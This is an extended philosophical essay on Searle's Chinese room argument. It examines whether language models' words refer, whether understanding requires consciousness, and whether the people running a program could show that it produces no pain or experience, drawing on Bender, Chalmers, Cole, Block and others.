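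Pattern recognition is more of a problem for Searle if the program does it rather than the operator. Suppose the rules tell the operator to count which symbols occur together, keep tables of the results, and use them to answer later questions. The tables might come to distinguish planets from satellites even if the operator never noticed. A supporter of the systems reply could then point to the tables when claiming that the system has learned something the operator hasn't.

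### Words with a history

Perhaps a speaker can use a word to refer to something without first learning what the word refers to. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear: ants happen to trace it in the sand, or a logic student texts it after reading the same mistake in a short article.

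The ants haven't said anything, but Luke has said something false about Peano, since Gödel proved the result. Luke's words are about Peano even though his only substantial belief about Peano is false and he couldn't tell Peano from Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen follow the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who held that a word's reference depends largely on its history. On this view, Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano because Luke belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano himself.

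A language model's training text has the same history. If the model counts as a member of the community, its "Peano" also refers to Peano, although it has never had contact with him. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved that it is a member. One reason for doubt is that using a word to refer may require intending to use it as others do. Mandelkern and Linzen think this intention could be very undemanding, because young children refer to things without thinking about linguistic communities, but they leave open whether a model can have it.

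This argument doesn't contradict the octopus example, because it addresses a different question. Bender and Koller asked whether a system can *learn* the relation between words and the world, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether its words *have* that relation. The octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts even if the octopus couldn't pick one out. The same could be true of the answers from Searle's room, since the Chinese word for "hamburger" has a history that leads back to hamburgers whether or not the operator knows it. Mandelkern and Linzen set aside whether the model itself, as distinct from its words, refers to anything. Their argument therefore gives some reason to think that a model's words have meaning, but much less reason to think that the model means what it says.

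Bender's emphasis on communication is more relevant to that second question. A listener has to work out what a speaker is trying to convey, and Bender and Koller argue that children learn to do this by attending to the same things as the people around them. They cite a study in which babies learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when a person in the room spoke to them, but not when they heard the sounds on television or radio. Bender (2025) still contrasts the social setting in which children learn with a language model's training on text. The research is good evidence about how children learn, but not about what every possible learner needs.

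### What happened to the predicted failure

Bender and Koller gave the bear emergency as a prompt to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The model's output was "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about both bears and coconut catapults, so the story's prediction about what such systems would be able to write has turned out to be wrong.

Bender and Koller can't explain this by saying that chatbots have read far more than the octopus, because they held that no amount of text would be enough. They argued that people keep saying new things, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner can also find general rules, just as someone who has learned to add doesn't need to memorise every sum.

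Bender and Koller have a better defence, which is that their claim covers only systems trained purely to predict strings of text. Developers also train current chatbots on images, people's ratings of their answers and the results of running code. Bender and Koller allowed that such extra information might teach a system something about meaning. So the chatbots' success doesn't strictly refute them, but their argument no longer applies directly to the best-known systems.

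Even pure text is less isolated from the world than the story suggests. Bender and Koller imagined a model that learns from all the Java programs on the code-sharing site GitHub without seeing what any of them does. They thought it would be absurd to expect the model to work out a program's output. Colleagues pointed out that the code on GitHub includes tests that state what a program should return for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that these tests provide partial grounding, and that a learner could use them only if its developers had equipped it to recognise them.

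The last part of that reply is doubtful. A test stating that adding 2 and 3 should give 5 is also text, and a model that has learned the rule for addition will predict it better. Ordinary writing also records what people did and what happened next, including in encounters with bears. A model that receives only text still can't look at a pile of fruit and pick out the coconut, but that is because it can't see.

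The octopus's failure would not have shown much about understanding anyway. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deflating Deflationism* that a failed task counts against an ability only if nothing else explains the failure equally well. Language models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", for instance, because they receive words in chunks rather than as separate letters. Likewise, someone who knows nothing about bears or weapons might understand A's message perfectly but have no useful advice.

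Good advice doesn't settle the matter either. Grzankowski and colleagues think that a system's fluent conversation is a reason to credit it with beliefs and knowledge, unless we find a reason not to. Searle thought he had found a reason not to. A chatbot that advises A well is the sort of machine he asked his readers to imagine, and he never predicted that computers would give bad answers.

His argument doesn't depend on anyone having written the chatbot's rules. A person with enough time could run the chatbot by hand, turning Chinese characters into numbers, multiplying and adding them according to instructions, and turning the results back into characters. They could also train it by hand, changing its internal numbers slightly after each wrong prediction, and still not know which character meant "bear".

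## Does a lack of understanding show a lack of consciousness?

Someone who ran a Chinese chatbot by hand, without learning which character meant "bear", might conclude that the chatbot doesn't understand the word either. Searle eventually also concluded that running a program is not enough for consciousness. He meant phenomenal consciousness, which is experience as it feels to whoever has it, such as the painfulness of a burn or the taste of a hamburger. The operator's ignorance of Chinese is not direct evidence about experience, so this second conclusion depends on some connection between understanding and consciousness.

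### How consciousness came into the argument

In 1979, a year before he published the Chinese room argument, Searle wrote that only beings capable of conscious states can have intentional states, which are states that are about something. He admitted that he didn't know how to demonstrate this. His 1980 paper concluded that running a program is not enough for intentionality, without using any premise about consciousness.

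In 1990 Searle formulated his belief as the Connection Principle, which he defended again in a 1992 book. According to the principle, an unconscious state can be about something only if it could in principle become conscious. Your belief that Paris is in France was probably unconscious a minute ago, but you can bring it to mind. The growth of your fingernails is also unconscious, but it could never become a conscious thought, and it isn't about anything.

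Searle's argument for the principle starts from the fact that we always think of things in some particular way. A customer may want the dish of the day without wanting a hamburger, even if the dish of the day is a hamburger. Searle held that facts about nerve cells and behaviour could never fully settle which of these the customer wants. He concluded that if the desire is unconscious, only the way it would appear in consciousness can make it a desire for the dish of the day rather than for a hamburger.

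The philosopher Uriah Kriegel separates two claims that Searle made here. The first is that nothing could have intentional states unless it could have conscious ones. The second is that every unconscious intentional state could itself become conscious. In *What Is The Connection Principle?*, Fodor and Lepore find the first claim plausible and say that psychologists can accept it, because the creatures they study are all conscious at least some of the time. The second claim is more controversial, since linguists often suppose that people unconsciously follow grammatical rules that they could never bring to mind.

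Fodor and Lepore test the claim about individual states on words that are on the tip of your tongue. Your guesses at such a word will have the right first letter and the right number of syllables more often than chance would predict, so some unconscious state seems to represent the word. On a standard account, that state becomes conscious when its activity passes a threshold, and it then has very different effects. Fodor and Lepore argue that a state with such different effects might no longer be the same state, much as a particular whisper might not have been the same event if it had been a shout. Some unconscious states might therefore be unable to become conscious, even if meaning depends on consciousness in some way.

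They concede that this objection is technical. Their more serious complaint is that Searle never explains the connection. They say he thinks potential consciousness must distinguish real intentionality from the imitation because he can't think of anything else that would, and that he has no account of why it shouldn't be relative humidity instead. In *Consciousness and accessibility*, a commentary on Searle's 1990 paper, Block doubts that many cognitive scientists care whether such deeply unconscious processes count as mental.

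The claim about beings is enough for an argument about computers, because it implies that a machine that could never be conscious could never think about anything.

Searle extended the room's conclusion to consciousness in 2010, but his example was still that he wouldn't understand Chinese by following a program's steps. David Cole, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the argument, thinks the 1980 version doesn't directly support that extension, but he also reports Chalmers's view that consciousness was the real issue, as Searle's later writings make clear. Cole and Chalmers can both be right, because Searle may have cared most about consciousness without giving an argument about it.

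### Dogs, operators and moods

Even if understanding requires consciousness, a program's failure to produce understanding doesn't show that it produces no consciousness. Dogs can't follow a story in Chinese or any other language, but they feel pain when someone steps on their paws. Cole imagines a sophisticated robot with a dog's level of consciousness and a dog's beliefs and desires, but no understanding of language. The operator in the room is also conscious the whole time, though he understands no Chinese.

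If understanding requires consciousness, as in Searle's connection between the two, then a computer shown by other means not to be conscious would understand nothing. But the room was supposed to be the evidence that the computer is not conscious, and it starts from a lack of understanding. It would need the reverse inference, which Searle's connection doesn't support.

The inference from a lack of understanding to a lack of consciousness would work if consciousness required intentionality, meaning states that are about something. Searle couldn't use this premise because he held that some conscious states, such as general anxiety, are not about anything. On his account, a machine without any thoughts might still feel anxious.

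Horgan and Tienson argue that even the standard examples of experience have content that is inseparable from how they feel. When you see a red pen, you see the red as belonging to a pen that lies on a table at some distance from you. If every experience is like this, including every mood, then a thing with no intentionality has no consciousness, and Searle's conclusion about intentionality implies one about consciousness.

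This repair is valid, but it needs the strong premise that programs can't produce intentionality of any kind. The operator reports only that he doesn't know what some Chinese characters mean. Many doubts about meaning in computers also concern missing links with the world. Those doubts are less relevant here, since you can have an experience of the kind that Horgan and Tienson describe when you dream about a red pen, although there is no pen in front of you.

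### Is missing experience the best explanation?

Consciousness might instead explain why the operator understands English but not Chinese, even though his answers are equally good in both. The difference may lie in how it feels to read each language. When he reads "he ordered a hamburger", he has an experience of grasping what happened, but when he reads the Chinese sentence, he sees only squiggles.

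The philosopher Terence Horgan interpreted the room this way in 2013, taking its "real moral" to be that original intentionality requires inner states whose felt character is itself about something, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This fits the phenomenal intentionality theory. The encyclopedia's entry *Phenomenal Intentionality* says the theory tries to explain aboutness by experience instead of by causes, information or functional roles. In *The Phenomenal Intentionality Research Program*, Kriegel says the guiding idea is that aboutness first enters the world with a certain kind of experience. Things without experiences can then have derived intentionality.

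Harnad came to a similar view after years of work on how symbols could get their meaning from contact with the world. According to Cole, Harnad argued in 2012 that a robot with such contact would still lack feeling, in particular the feeling of understanding.

If these philosophers are right, the operator fails to understand because he lacks an experience. But he also learned the English word "hamburger" by seeing and eating hamburgers, or from people who had, whereas he learned the Chinese character from a rulebook. A causal theory of meaning can explain his failure by this difference alone. *Searle and the "deep unconscious"*, a reply to the Connection Principle, draws on Ruth Millikan's version of such a theory, which defines intentionality without mentioning consciousness. Her version requires a history of learning that the operator has for the English word but not for the Chinese character.

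The two cases also differ in what the operator can do with the information. *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (Masley 2026) explains Block's distinction between phenomenal and access consciousness. Information is access conscious when it is available to many parts of the mind at once, which we can describe without mentioning how anything feels. The English sentence makes information about a hamburger available to the operator's memory, imagination and speech, so he can retell the story or notice that he is hungry. The Chinese sentence does not make that information available to them, so he obviously lacks access to it, though he may lack other things too.

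Supporters of the systems reply have yet another explanation, which is that the operator is only a part of whatever understands the Chinese.

The room can't show which of these explanations is best. Suppose a friend teaches the operator some Chinese over dinner by pointing at each dish and naming it. In the same evening, the operator will connect the words with food, become able to use the information they convey, and start to feel that they are meaningful. To show that the feeling is what matters, we would need a case in which it was present without the other two changes, or absent despite them.

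Cole describes a case in which your experience doesn't match what you seem to understand. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer 12, but your experience was of hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If experience fixes what we understand, you misunderstood the question and somehow answered it correctly. It seems more natural to say that you understood it while having a strange experience, particularly if you went on to use the answer sensibly. Defenders of Horgan's view could reply that such a case is impossible, but they would need to explain why.

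If experience alone determined what a mental state is about, the two would have to vary together in a certain way. Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, argue that Horgan and his colleagues haven't established this. They are especially doubtful about intentionality outside perception, which would include understanding a story about a restaurant. Hauser adds that if a mark on paper needs something to connect it with hamburgers, so does a feeling.

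Even if missing experience is the right explanation, it doesn't establish Searle's 2010 conclusion. The operator lacks the experience of understanding Chinese but has others, including boredom. A machine might similarly lack the experience of understanding Chinese and still see colours or feel pain.

### Replacing "semantics" with "consciousness"

Searle's derivation from premises about syntax had no operator in it, so perhaps it can reach consciousness without going through understanding at all. With "consciousness" in place of "semantics", it runs:

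1. Programs are purely syntactic.
2. Human minds are conscious.
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes consciousness nor suffices for it.
4. So programs neither constitute conscious minds nor suffice for them.

The argument doesn't need its second premise to conclude that a program is not enough for consciousness. That conclusion follows from the other two premises, and the third nearly states it. Once we agree that programs are syntax, saying that syntax is not enough for consciousness amounts to saying that programs are not enough. Anyone who thinks the right program would produce consciousness will therefore reject the third premise.

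Critics complained that Searle's original premise also begged the question, but his example of reading the same symbols as chess moves or stock-market predictions gave it some support. The example doesn't support a similar premise about consciousness, because whether a machine is in pain is not a question about how to read its symbols. Computers also have properties that the definition of a formal system doesn't mention, such as heat, so the fact that logicians can define a formal system without mentioning consciousness doesn't show that computers lack it.

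Hauser put the original derivation into logical notation, and his analysis makes the difficulty with the new version easy to see. Let *P* mean "is a program of the right kind", *F* "is formal" and *C* "is conscious". The third premise could mean

¬∀*x*(*Fx* → *Cx*),

which is to say that not everything formal is conscious. This is certainly true, since a sum on a blackboard is formal and feels nothing. But it leaves open that every program of the right kind is conscious when it runs. To exclude that, we need

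¬∀*x*(*Px* → *Cx*),

or "not every program of the right kind is conscious", and this is what the argument was supposed to prove.

Hauser found the same gap in the original derivation. He noticed that the room would fill it if we accepted the operator's report, because the operator is running a program of the right kind and still doesn't know what the symbols mean. The room can't fill the gap in the new version, because the operator is already conscious.

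### What the connection costs

Dennett thought that Searle's argument had depended on consciousness all along. Searle had allowed that a robot might get about in the world successfully and still be a "total zombie". (In philosophy, a zombie is a being that behaves exactly as a person does but has no experiences.) Dennett took this to show that Searle's case rested on the operator's first-person point of view, and that the premises about syntax were a distraction. He therefore accused Searle of confusing meaning with awareness of meaning, and complained that Searle hadn't considered that meaning might be unconscious.

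The Connection Principle gave Searle an answer to this 1987 objection in 1990. He could now say that unconscious states can have meaning, provided that they could become conscious. This view makes meaning depend on possible awareness without confusing the two. But Searle still needs to give a reason for the dependence, and Fodor and Lepore couldn't find one in his book.

Hauser calls Searle's trust in the operator's own report a Cartesian bias, after René Descartes. Cole compares it with Descartes's inference that he could exist without a body because he could imagine himself without one.

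Searle replied in 1988 that the story is only a reminder and doesn't depend on an intuition about whether the operator understands. He also denied that understanding is a feeling. Hauser finds this hard to square with Searle's later statement that the mind consists of qualia, or felt experiences, "right down to the ground". The two claims may be compatible. A person who is fast asleep still understands English, so understanding can't be a feeling, but she could wake up and think consciously in English. As for Descartes, Searle answered that he is not a dualist, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, because he takes consciousness to be a product and feature of the brain.

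Hauser's objection is weaker against an argument about consciousness. People are often wrong about whether they have understood something, but it is much harder for them to be wrong about whether they are in pain. If the operator says that handling the symbols doesn't hurt, we should believe him. But his report is only about his own experience, and the disagreement is over whether anything else in the room has experiences.

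Tying understanding to consciousness also makes understanding impossible to detect from outside. Dennett illustrates this with Searle's example of opening up your own head and finding silicon chips. You would then know that silicon can produce a mind, because you know that you have one. But if surgeons found chips in someone else's head, her lifelong normal behavior would, on Searle's view, give you no reason to think that she had a mind. Dennett asks how Searle can then be sure about ordinary brains, since the brains of left-handed people might only imitate the ones that produce real intentionality. In a later exchange in The New York Review of Books, Dennett wrote that no scientific theory could be about Searle's brand of consciousness.

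Searle replied to doubts about other minds that cognitive science presupposes that minds exist and that we can know about them, just as physics presupposes physical objects. This assumption is sensible for other people, whose brains are very like our own. It doesn't help us decide whether a robot or an alien understands anything, and Cole warns that it might be risky to tell aliens that we can't credit them with understanding until we have scanned their brains.

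Cole argues that natural selection would face the same problem as Dennett's surgeons. Selection works through behaviour, so if a creature that really understands and one that merely processes information would act alike in every situation, selection can't favour the one that understands. Genuine understanding would then be epiphenomenal, meaning that it has no effects. To illustrate, Cole imagines someone telling a robot companion how sad it is that it understands nothing. The robot agrees, mentions that an American philosopher proved this long ago, and suggests they return to discussing the unreliable narrator in Brontë's novels.

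The evolutionary objection is less convincing than the one about detection. Selection favours a trait over the alternatives that actually arise, even if others would have worked equally well. Muscles evolved because they move limbs, although an electric motor can do that too. Similarly, consciousness may have evolved because it helped animals understand their surroundings, even if engineers could one day get the same behaviour without it. Searle can accept this because he thinks consciousness has effects. He would have a problem if he also thought our ancestors had competed with zombies that had ordinary human brains, but he holds that such brains cause consciousness.

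The difficulty about detection is harder for Searle to avoid. Under most theories of consciousness, it is somewhat hard to tell which other creatures are conscious. Because Searle connects understanding to consciousness, his view makes understanding equally hard to detect. Yet we otherwise seem able to test for it, as when we ask a child questions about a story to find out whether they understood it. Cole points out that we also say toddlers and dogs understand a little language, and that it isn't clear we are claiming anything about their hidden experiences when we say this.

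Some recent writers on AI treat understanding and consciousness as separate questions. Masley argues that current models really think and understand, but does not claim that they have phenomenal consciousness. In his view, thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and where they do, they depend on aspects of access consciousness that current models can reproduce. He compares "understand" with "lift". Only people and animals lifted things before there were machines, but nobody now objects to saying that a forklift lifts a crate. Grzankowski and colleagues are also more willing to say that language models have beliefs and knowledge than that they have phenomenal consciousness.

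Searle would reject the comparison with forklifts, because it assumes that we can recognise understanding, like lifting, by its results. Masley's appeal to access is more persuasive. A chatbot that reads the restaurant story can retell it, translate it, and work out what the man would have done if the hamburger had been good. The operator can do these things with the Chinese version only by going back to the rulebook. If these abilities are what we mean by understanding, a chatbot could understand the story whether or not it feels anything.

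## Can the people who carry out a program show that it is not conscious?

The operator in Searle's room can't test whether a program produces consciousness, because he is conscious before he starts. But he may well be free of pain, so if someone wrote a program to produce pain, he could run it and report whether it hurt. An argument based on his report would be about experience directly, so it wouldn't need any link between experience and understanding.

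### A program for pain

Mandik, in *Robot Pain*, sets out an argument of this kind. Mandik first imagines the room inside the head of a large robot with a sprained ankle. The operator follows rules that make the robot move and talk as if the ankle hurt. The second version has no robot. Searle has memorised the program and taken enough painkillers or local anaesthetic to feel no pain. When people poke him, he sees them do it, and the program tells him how to react, so anyone watching would think he was suffering. With small changes of wording, the argument runs:

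1. If robots can feel pain, there is some program that would put anyone who ran it in pain, solely because they ran it.
2. Searle could run any program without seeming to himself to be in pain.
3. If people don't seem to themselves to be in pain, they aren't in pain.
4. So Searle could run any program without being in pain as a result.
5. So robots can't feel pain.

The first premise ignores the possibility that a robot's hardware might cause it pain, so the argument shows at most that no program is enough for pain. The painkillers are also a problem, because if they stopped the operator from feeling any pain, he would feel none even if the program did produce it in him. They would need to block only the pain from the poking. In a simpler version, the operator would sit comfortably without drugs, and the robot would have the sprained ankle.

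The same argument works for other experiences. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers describes an operator in a black-and-white room who runs a program for having a sensation of red but has no such sensation himself. *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020) supports Searle by comparing his responses to the same joke in English and in Chinese. The English joke might make him laugh, but he could respond to the Chinese one with the characters for laughter without laughing himself.

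Chalmers thinks the debate is clearest when it is about experience, because some well-known replies to Searle then become irrelevant. For example, giving the room a camera and arms might help to explain how a symbol could be about hamburgers, but it doesn't make it more plausible that something in the room is conscious.

The operator's report can settle the matter only if he lacks the experience at the start. Pain, red and amusement all meet this requirement, but each has to be tested separately, because a program that failed to produce pain might still produce another experience. If it produced boredom, the operator would find it hard to tell the program's boredom from his own.

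For the argument to work, the operator must also notice if he gains the experience. Mandik rejects this third premise because it implies that nobody can be in pain without being aware of it. According to the philosopher David Rosenthal, a pain is conscious only if the person also has a thought about being in pain. Without that thought, the pain still exists but is unconscious. On this theory, the operator might be in pain without being aware of it.

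Mandik's objection doesn't help much with his original question of whether robots could consciously suffer as people do. On Rosenthal's theory, an operator who never has the thought that he is in pain has no conscious pain. So if we replace "pain" with "conscious pain" throughout the argument, Rosenthal could accept the third premise.

The remaining requirement is that the operator would feel any pain the program produced. This is far from obvious in the robot version, where the robot has the sprained ankle and does the complaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about sight. If we asked the robot in Chinese what it sees, it might mention an old friend, but if we phoned the operator and asked him in English, he might say "These same four walls". His answer is surely true of him, but it is evidence against the robot having a visual experience only if he would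 have had that experience too.

### A second mind

According to the virtual mind reply, running the program might create a mind distinct from both the operator and the whole system. That mind could be in pain while the operator felt fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares such a mind to a character in a video game. One console can run a game with a clever character who speaks Chinese and a stupid one who speaks only English, but the console can't be both clever and stupid.

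Marvin Minsky, John McCarthy, and Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher all suggested a reply of this kind when Searle's paper first appeared. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1980) considered the case in which the operator memorises the rules. He called the operator Hyde and the process that Hyde carries out in his head Jekyll. Everyone agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but McCarthy held that Jekyll does, provided that he meets the other conditions for understanding. Unlike the characters in Stevenson's novel, who take turns using one body, Hyde runs a program that specifies Jekyll.

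McCarthy (1990), in *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, pointed out that computers do this all the time. An interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs, can run a chess program without containing any rules of chess, so we wouldn't look inside the interpreter to find out how good the chess program is. McCarthy now called the operator's usual personality Man1 and the personality of the process Man2, and said that only Man2 knows Chinese.

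The philosopher Tim Maudlin applied the reply to consciousness in 1989, while discussing whether an imaginary computer made of water buckets could have experiences. He thought Searle had done nothing to rule out "simultaneously existing disjoint mentalities", or two separate minds existing at the same time.

Cole developed the reply by asking what the people outside might say to the room. Schank's programs only answered questions about stories, but a program that could pass for a person would also have to answer questions such as "How tall are you?" and "What did you have for breakfast?" Its answers in Chinese wouldn't describe Searle's height or his breakfast. Nothing about his personality would affect them except his willingness to work hard. Cole concluded that if anyone understands the Chinese, it is not Searle.

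In another example, one program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The answers in each language express a different set of memories and beliefs and deny any knowledge of the other language. If both sets of answers come from minds, there must be two minds, since a single mind can't both know Korean and not know it. So at least one of them is not the operator's mind, and Cole argues that neither is.

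These examples show that the operator might not know if running the program produced a second mind, but they do not show that it produces one. A novelist can write letters from two characters who have never heard of each other, though neither character exists. The comparison with video games has the same weakness. A game may contain a wounded soldier who is quite different from the console, but few players think that the soldier is in pain. However, Cole needs only the possibility of a second mind, because Searle's argument is supposed to rule it out.

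Chalmers explains what the operator does if he isn't the one with the experience. He calls the operator a "demon" and gives him one slip of paper for each neuron of a Chinese speaker who is looking at a red apple. The demon runs between the slips, changing each one according to what is written on the others, so the slips affect one another just as the neurons did. Chalmers thinks any experience comes from this pattern of effects, and the demon is only a "causal facilitator". A simple device that looked up each change could replace the demon without changing the pattern among the slips, even though the device would have no experiences to report.

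In a related point, the philosopher Margaret Boden argued in 1988 that nobody looks to the point of view of an ordinary computer's processor to learn what the program feels like, because the processor isn't conscious. Searle put a conscious person in its place and invited readers to take that person's point of view.

Zinbiel, in *Searle's Inside Man*, imagines a room with separate slots for English and Chinese. If someone asks the operator in English whether he knows what the conversation is about, he answers directly that he doesn't. The same question in Chinese goes through the program, which produces the answer "Of course I know." Zinbiel traces the causes of each answer and finds that the rulebook plays no part in the English one. The operator uses his own brain to judge what he understands, even though he has seen every step of the program.

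We could ask in the same way whether anything hurts, and get a "no" in English and a "yes" in Chinese. The program would produce the "yes" whether or not anyone felt anything, so it is not good evidence of pain, but the "no" is not evidence about a second mind either.

### Does it help to memorise the rules?

Searle answered the systems reply by having the operator memorise the whole system. Mandik thinks this works, because Searle himself is now running the program. Applied to pain, the reasoning would be that the operator contains the whole process and isn't in pain, so the process produces no pain.

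However, a pain can be inside someone without being theirs. A woman late in pregnancy who feels comfortable can't conclude that the baby inside her feels no pain. The baby has its own brain, while the memorised program uses the operator's, but it isn't obvious that one brain can support only one mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole and Block both compare the memorised program to a case of multiple personality, with two persons in one head.

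Chalmers gives a similar description. Since nobody could memorise billions of rules and symbols, he supplies the demon with an enormous artificial memory. The pattern that copies the Chinese speaker's brain now lies in the interactions among the memory's billions of locations, while the demon's own thoughts depend on a different pattern. Chalmers concludes that two mental systems occupy the same physical space, and that moving the slips of paper into the demon's head needn't give him the experiences that go with them.

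Searle had considered a version of this idea in 1980. Some of his opponents said that the man who memorises the rules contains two subsystems, one that understands English and one that understands Chinese. Searle replied that the two aren't even alike. The English subsystem knows that the stories are about restaurants and hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He thought the Chinese subsystem was just the part of the English one that shuffles meaningless symbols.

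This describes what the operator knows while he follows the rules, which nobody disputes. Saying that the process he carries out knows no more than he does assumes that there is no Man2. Searle had a better point when he asked what reason anyone had to believe in the Chinese subsystem. The only reason he could find was that the man has a suitable program and gives the right answers, and he had offered the room to show that this isn't enough.

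It is reasonable to ask for evidence of a second mind, and the virtual mind reply doesn't provide any. But Searle claimed to have refuted strong AI, not just to have found it unsupported, so he has to show that running the program would not create a second mind. The operator's report can't show this, whether the rules are on paper or memorised. Memorising them helps against anyone who thinks that the room's paper and walls are part of what feels the pain, but it doesn't show whether everything that happens in the operator's head happens to the operator.

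### Harnad, Penrose and an experiment

In a written symposium in 1992, Harnad defended Searle against two supporters of virtual minds, Patrick Hayes and Don Perlis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that he scornfully dismisses their reply as a heroic resort to metaphysics. The reply would weaken the test he calls "Searle's Periscope", because if the program creates a second mind, the people carrying it out can use the test to check only their own minds.

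Defenders of strong AI already believed that running the right program creates a mind. If they are right, there is one mind when a computer runs the program and two when a person does, because the person already has one. If they are wrong, running the program adds no mind in either case. The second mind follows from what they already believed, so it is unfair to accuse them of inventing it just to escape Searle's argument.

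In 2002 the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose imagined a room the size of India, with the country's inhabitants doing the processing. He found it very implausible that their work would create a "disembodied" understanding that made no difference to anyone's own consciousness. But the understanding need not be disembodied, since on Chalmers's view it depends on physical causes and effects, though not on what the workers think about them. Each worker would do only a tiny part of the calculation, so it would be more surprising if they did notice the result.

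Christian Kaernbach reported in 2005 that he had tested the virtual mind reply on real people. His participants learned the arithmetic of a finite field, a number system with a limited number of members. One example is arithmetic on a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4. Four hours after 3 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 3 + 4 = 2. Kaernbach used letters instead of numbers, so someone learning this system might be told only that D and E give C. The participants first looked up the rules in a table and later worked from memory, like the operator who memorises the rulebook.

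Participants who didn't know what the letters stood for mastered the rules but reported no knowledge of the letters' meaning. Kaernbach then compared their reaction times with those of people who did know. If following the rules had given the first group some hidden knowledge of the numbers, both groups might have been fast and slow on the same problems. The patterns were very similar, but Kaernbach found no evidence of hidden knowledge. He could explain the similarity by how much the participants had to remember and by response priming, in which one item makes a person readier to give a certain answer.

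The experiment confirms that people can master symbols without learning what they mean. It is a poor test of virtual minds, because supporters of the reply need not believe that a small table of letters is enough to create one. A better program might create a mind without affecting the reaction times of the people running it, since a person follows the same steps either way. The experiment also tested for knowledge of numbers, not experience, so it doesn't bear directly on pain.

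### Mills, stadiums and telephones

Other thought experiments divide the work among many people, or leave people out of it. The oldest dates from 1714, when the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined a machine that could think and feel, enlarged until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another and nothing that could explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts.

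Anatoly Dneprov's short story "The Game", published in the Soviet Union in 1961, is closer to Searle's room. In it, 1,400 mathematics students fill a stadium. For four hours, each receives binary numbers from a neighbour, does a small calculation and passes on the result. The next day they learn that together they had translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian. The main character decides that even a perfect simulation of thinking is not thinking.

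Philosophers later used similar examples against functionalist accounts of pain. In a talk at MIT in 1974, Lawrence Davis described a giant robot in which telephone lines and offices full of people replace the parts of the nervous system involved in pain. As Dennett retells it, functionalists must say that the robot is in real pain whenever the staff carry out the right procedures, however bored they are.

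In Block's 1978 example, every citizen of China has a list of phone numbers and calls everyone on it when their own phone rings. They can stay silent, because only the pattern of calls matters. The lists make the calls match the firing of neurons in the brain of someone in pain. Block doubted that the nation could be in pain if none of its citizens were.

Searle also answered the brain simulator reply by imagining an operator working a network of water pipes, in which each connection stands for a synapse. The program tells the operator which valves to open, and the Chinese answers come out at the far end. In 1990, in reply to the idea that networks modelled on the brain might succeed where ordinary programs failed, he imagined a gym full of men who speak only English. They do the work of the network's nodes and connections, and none of them understands Chinese.

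In these examples, nobody can report on the whole program. Mandik points out that Leibniz's visitor is inside the machine but still observes it as an outsider, and so can't tell whether it feels anything. Searle's original room improved on this, because the operator could run the program himself and say what it was like. A citizen with a phone can describe only a few calls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar change in the water-pipe example, where Searle relies on the intuition that waterworks don't understand things as well as on his own failure to understand Chinese.

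Searle tried to connect the gym with the original room by arguing that one man working alone can compute anything a network can. He concluded that if the man doesn't understand Chinese by doing the computations, the network doesn't either. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that merely sharing the work among many people would produce a mind. But the argument again relies on a single operator, and his computations might produce a mind that isn't his.

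### Conscious neurons

These examples are persuasive because it seems absurd that a stadium or a country could have experiences of its own. In 1984, Cole designed a thought experiment to show that this reaction may be misleading. He imagined that each of his neurons was conscious and aware of everything it did, including receiving chemicals from its neighbours and releasing chemicals to others. The neurons would find it implausible that this activity produced a further consciousness, or an understanding of English that none of them had. They would be wrong, because their activity would produce Cole's consciousness, and he would understand English even if they all thought in Chinese and knew no English.

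Churchland and Churchland made a similar objection to the gym in Scientific American (1990). In their view, it doesn't matter that nobody in the gym understands Chinese, since no neuron understands English either. They also calculated that a brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> neurons with about 10<sup>3</sup> connections each, so with one person per connection Searle would need at least 10<sup>14</sup> people, or the populations of more than 10,000 Earths. If such a gym copied a brain faithfully, Churchland and Churchland would expect it to think, although they admit that this is not certain.

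Copeland calls it a fallacy to infer from the individual players' ignorance that the whole gym understands nothing. This is a fair criticism of Searle's remark that no one in the gym speaks a word of Chinese. It is less effective against Block, who can agree that wholes often have properties that their parts lack, as when a crowd surrounds a building. Block argues that pain seems to be the wrong sort of property for a country, however its citizens are arranged.

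Some functionalists try to avoid Block's example by requiring a more detailed copy of the brain. The philosopher Andy Clark accepts that a system with large working parts might perform the right functions without feeling anything. He thinks the functions that matter may be at the level of networks of neurons. This gives him a reason to reject Davis's robot, in which each office does the work of a large part of the nervous system. The same reason doesn't apply to Block's nation, which copies the brain neuron by neuron.

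A better reply to Block is that the same reasoning would apply to the brain. If we enlarged a brain until we could walk between its neurons, we would see chemicals moving about and nothing that looked like pain. Leibniz could accept this, because he didn't think that a thing made of parts could perceive anything, but Searle and Block can't treat it as evidence against consciousness, since they both accept that brains produce experiences. So not seeing how a system could be conscious is weak evidence that it isn't.

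Searle could answer that we have to accept that brains can be conscious, however strange that may seem, because each of us knows from experience that at least one is, while nobody knows this about a country with telephones. He would be right about this difference, and Cole's example of the neurons doesn't remove it. The example shows that the parts of a conscious system could be mistaken about the whole, but Cole already knew that the whole was conscious. The difference leaves us without good evidence about whether the nation of China is conscious, but it isn't evidence that the nation feels nothing.

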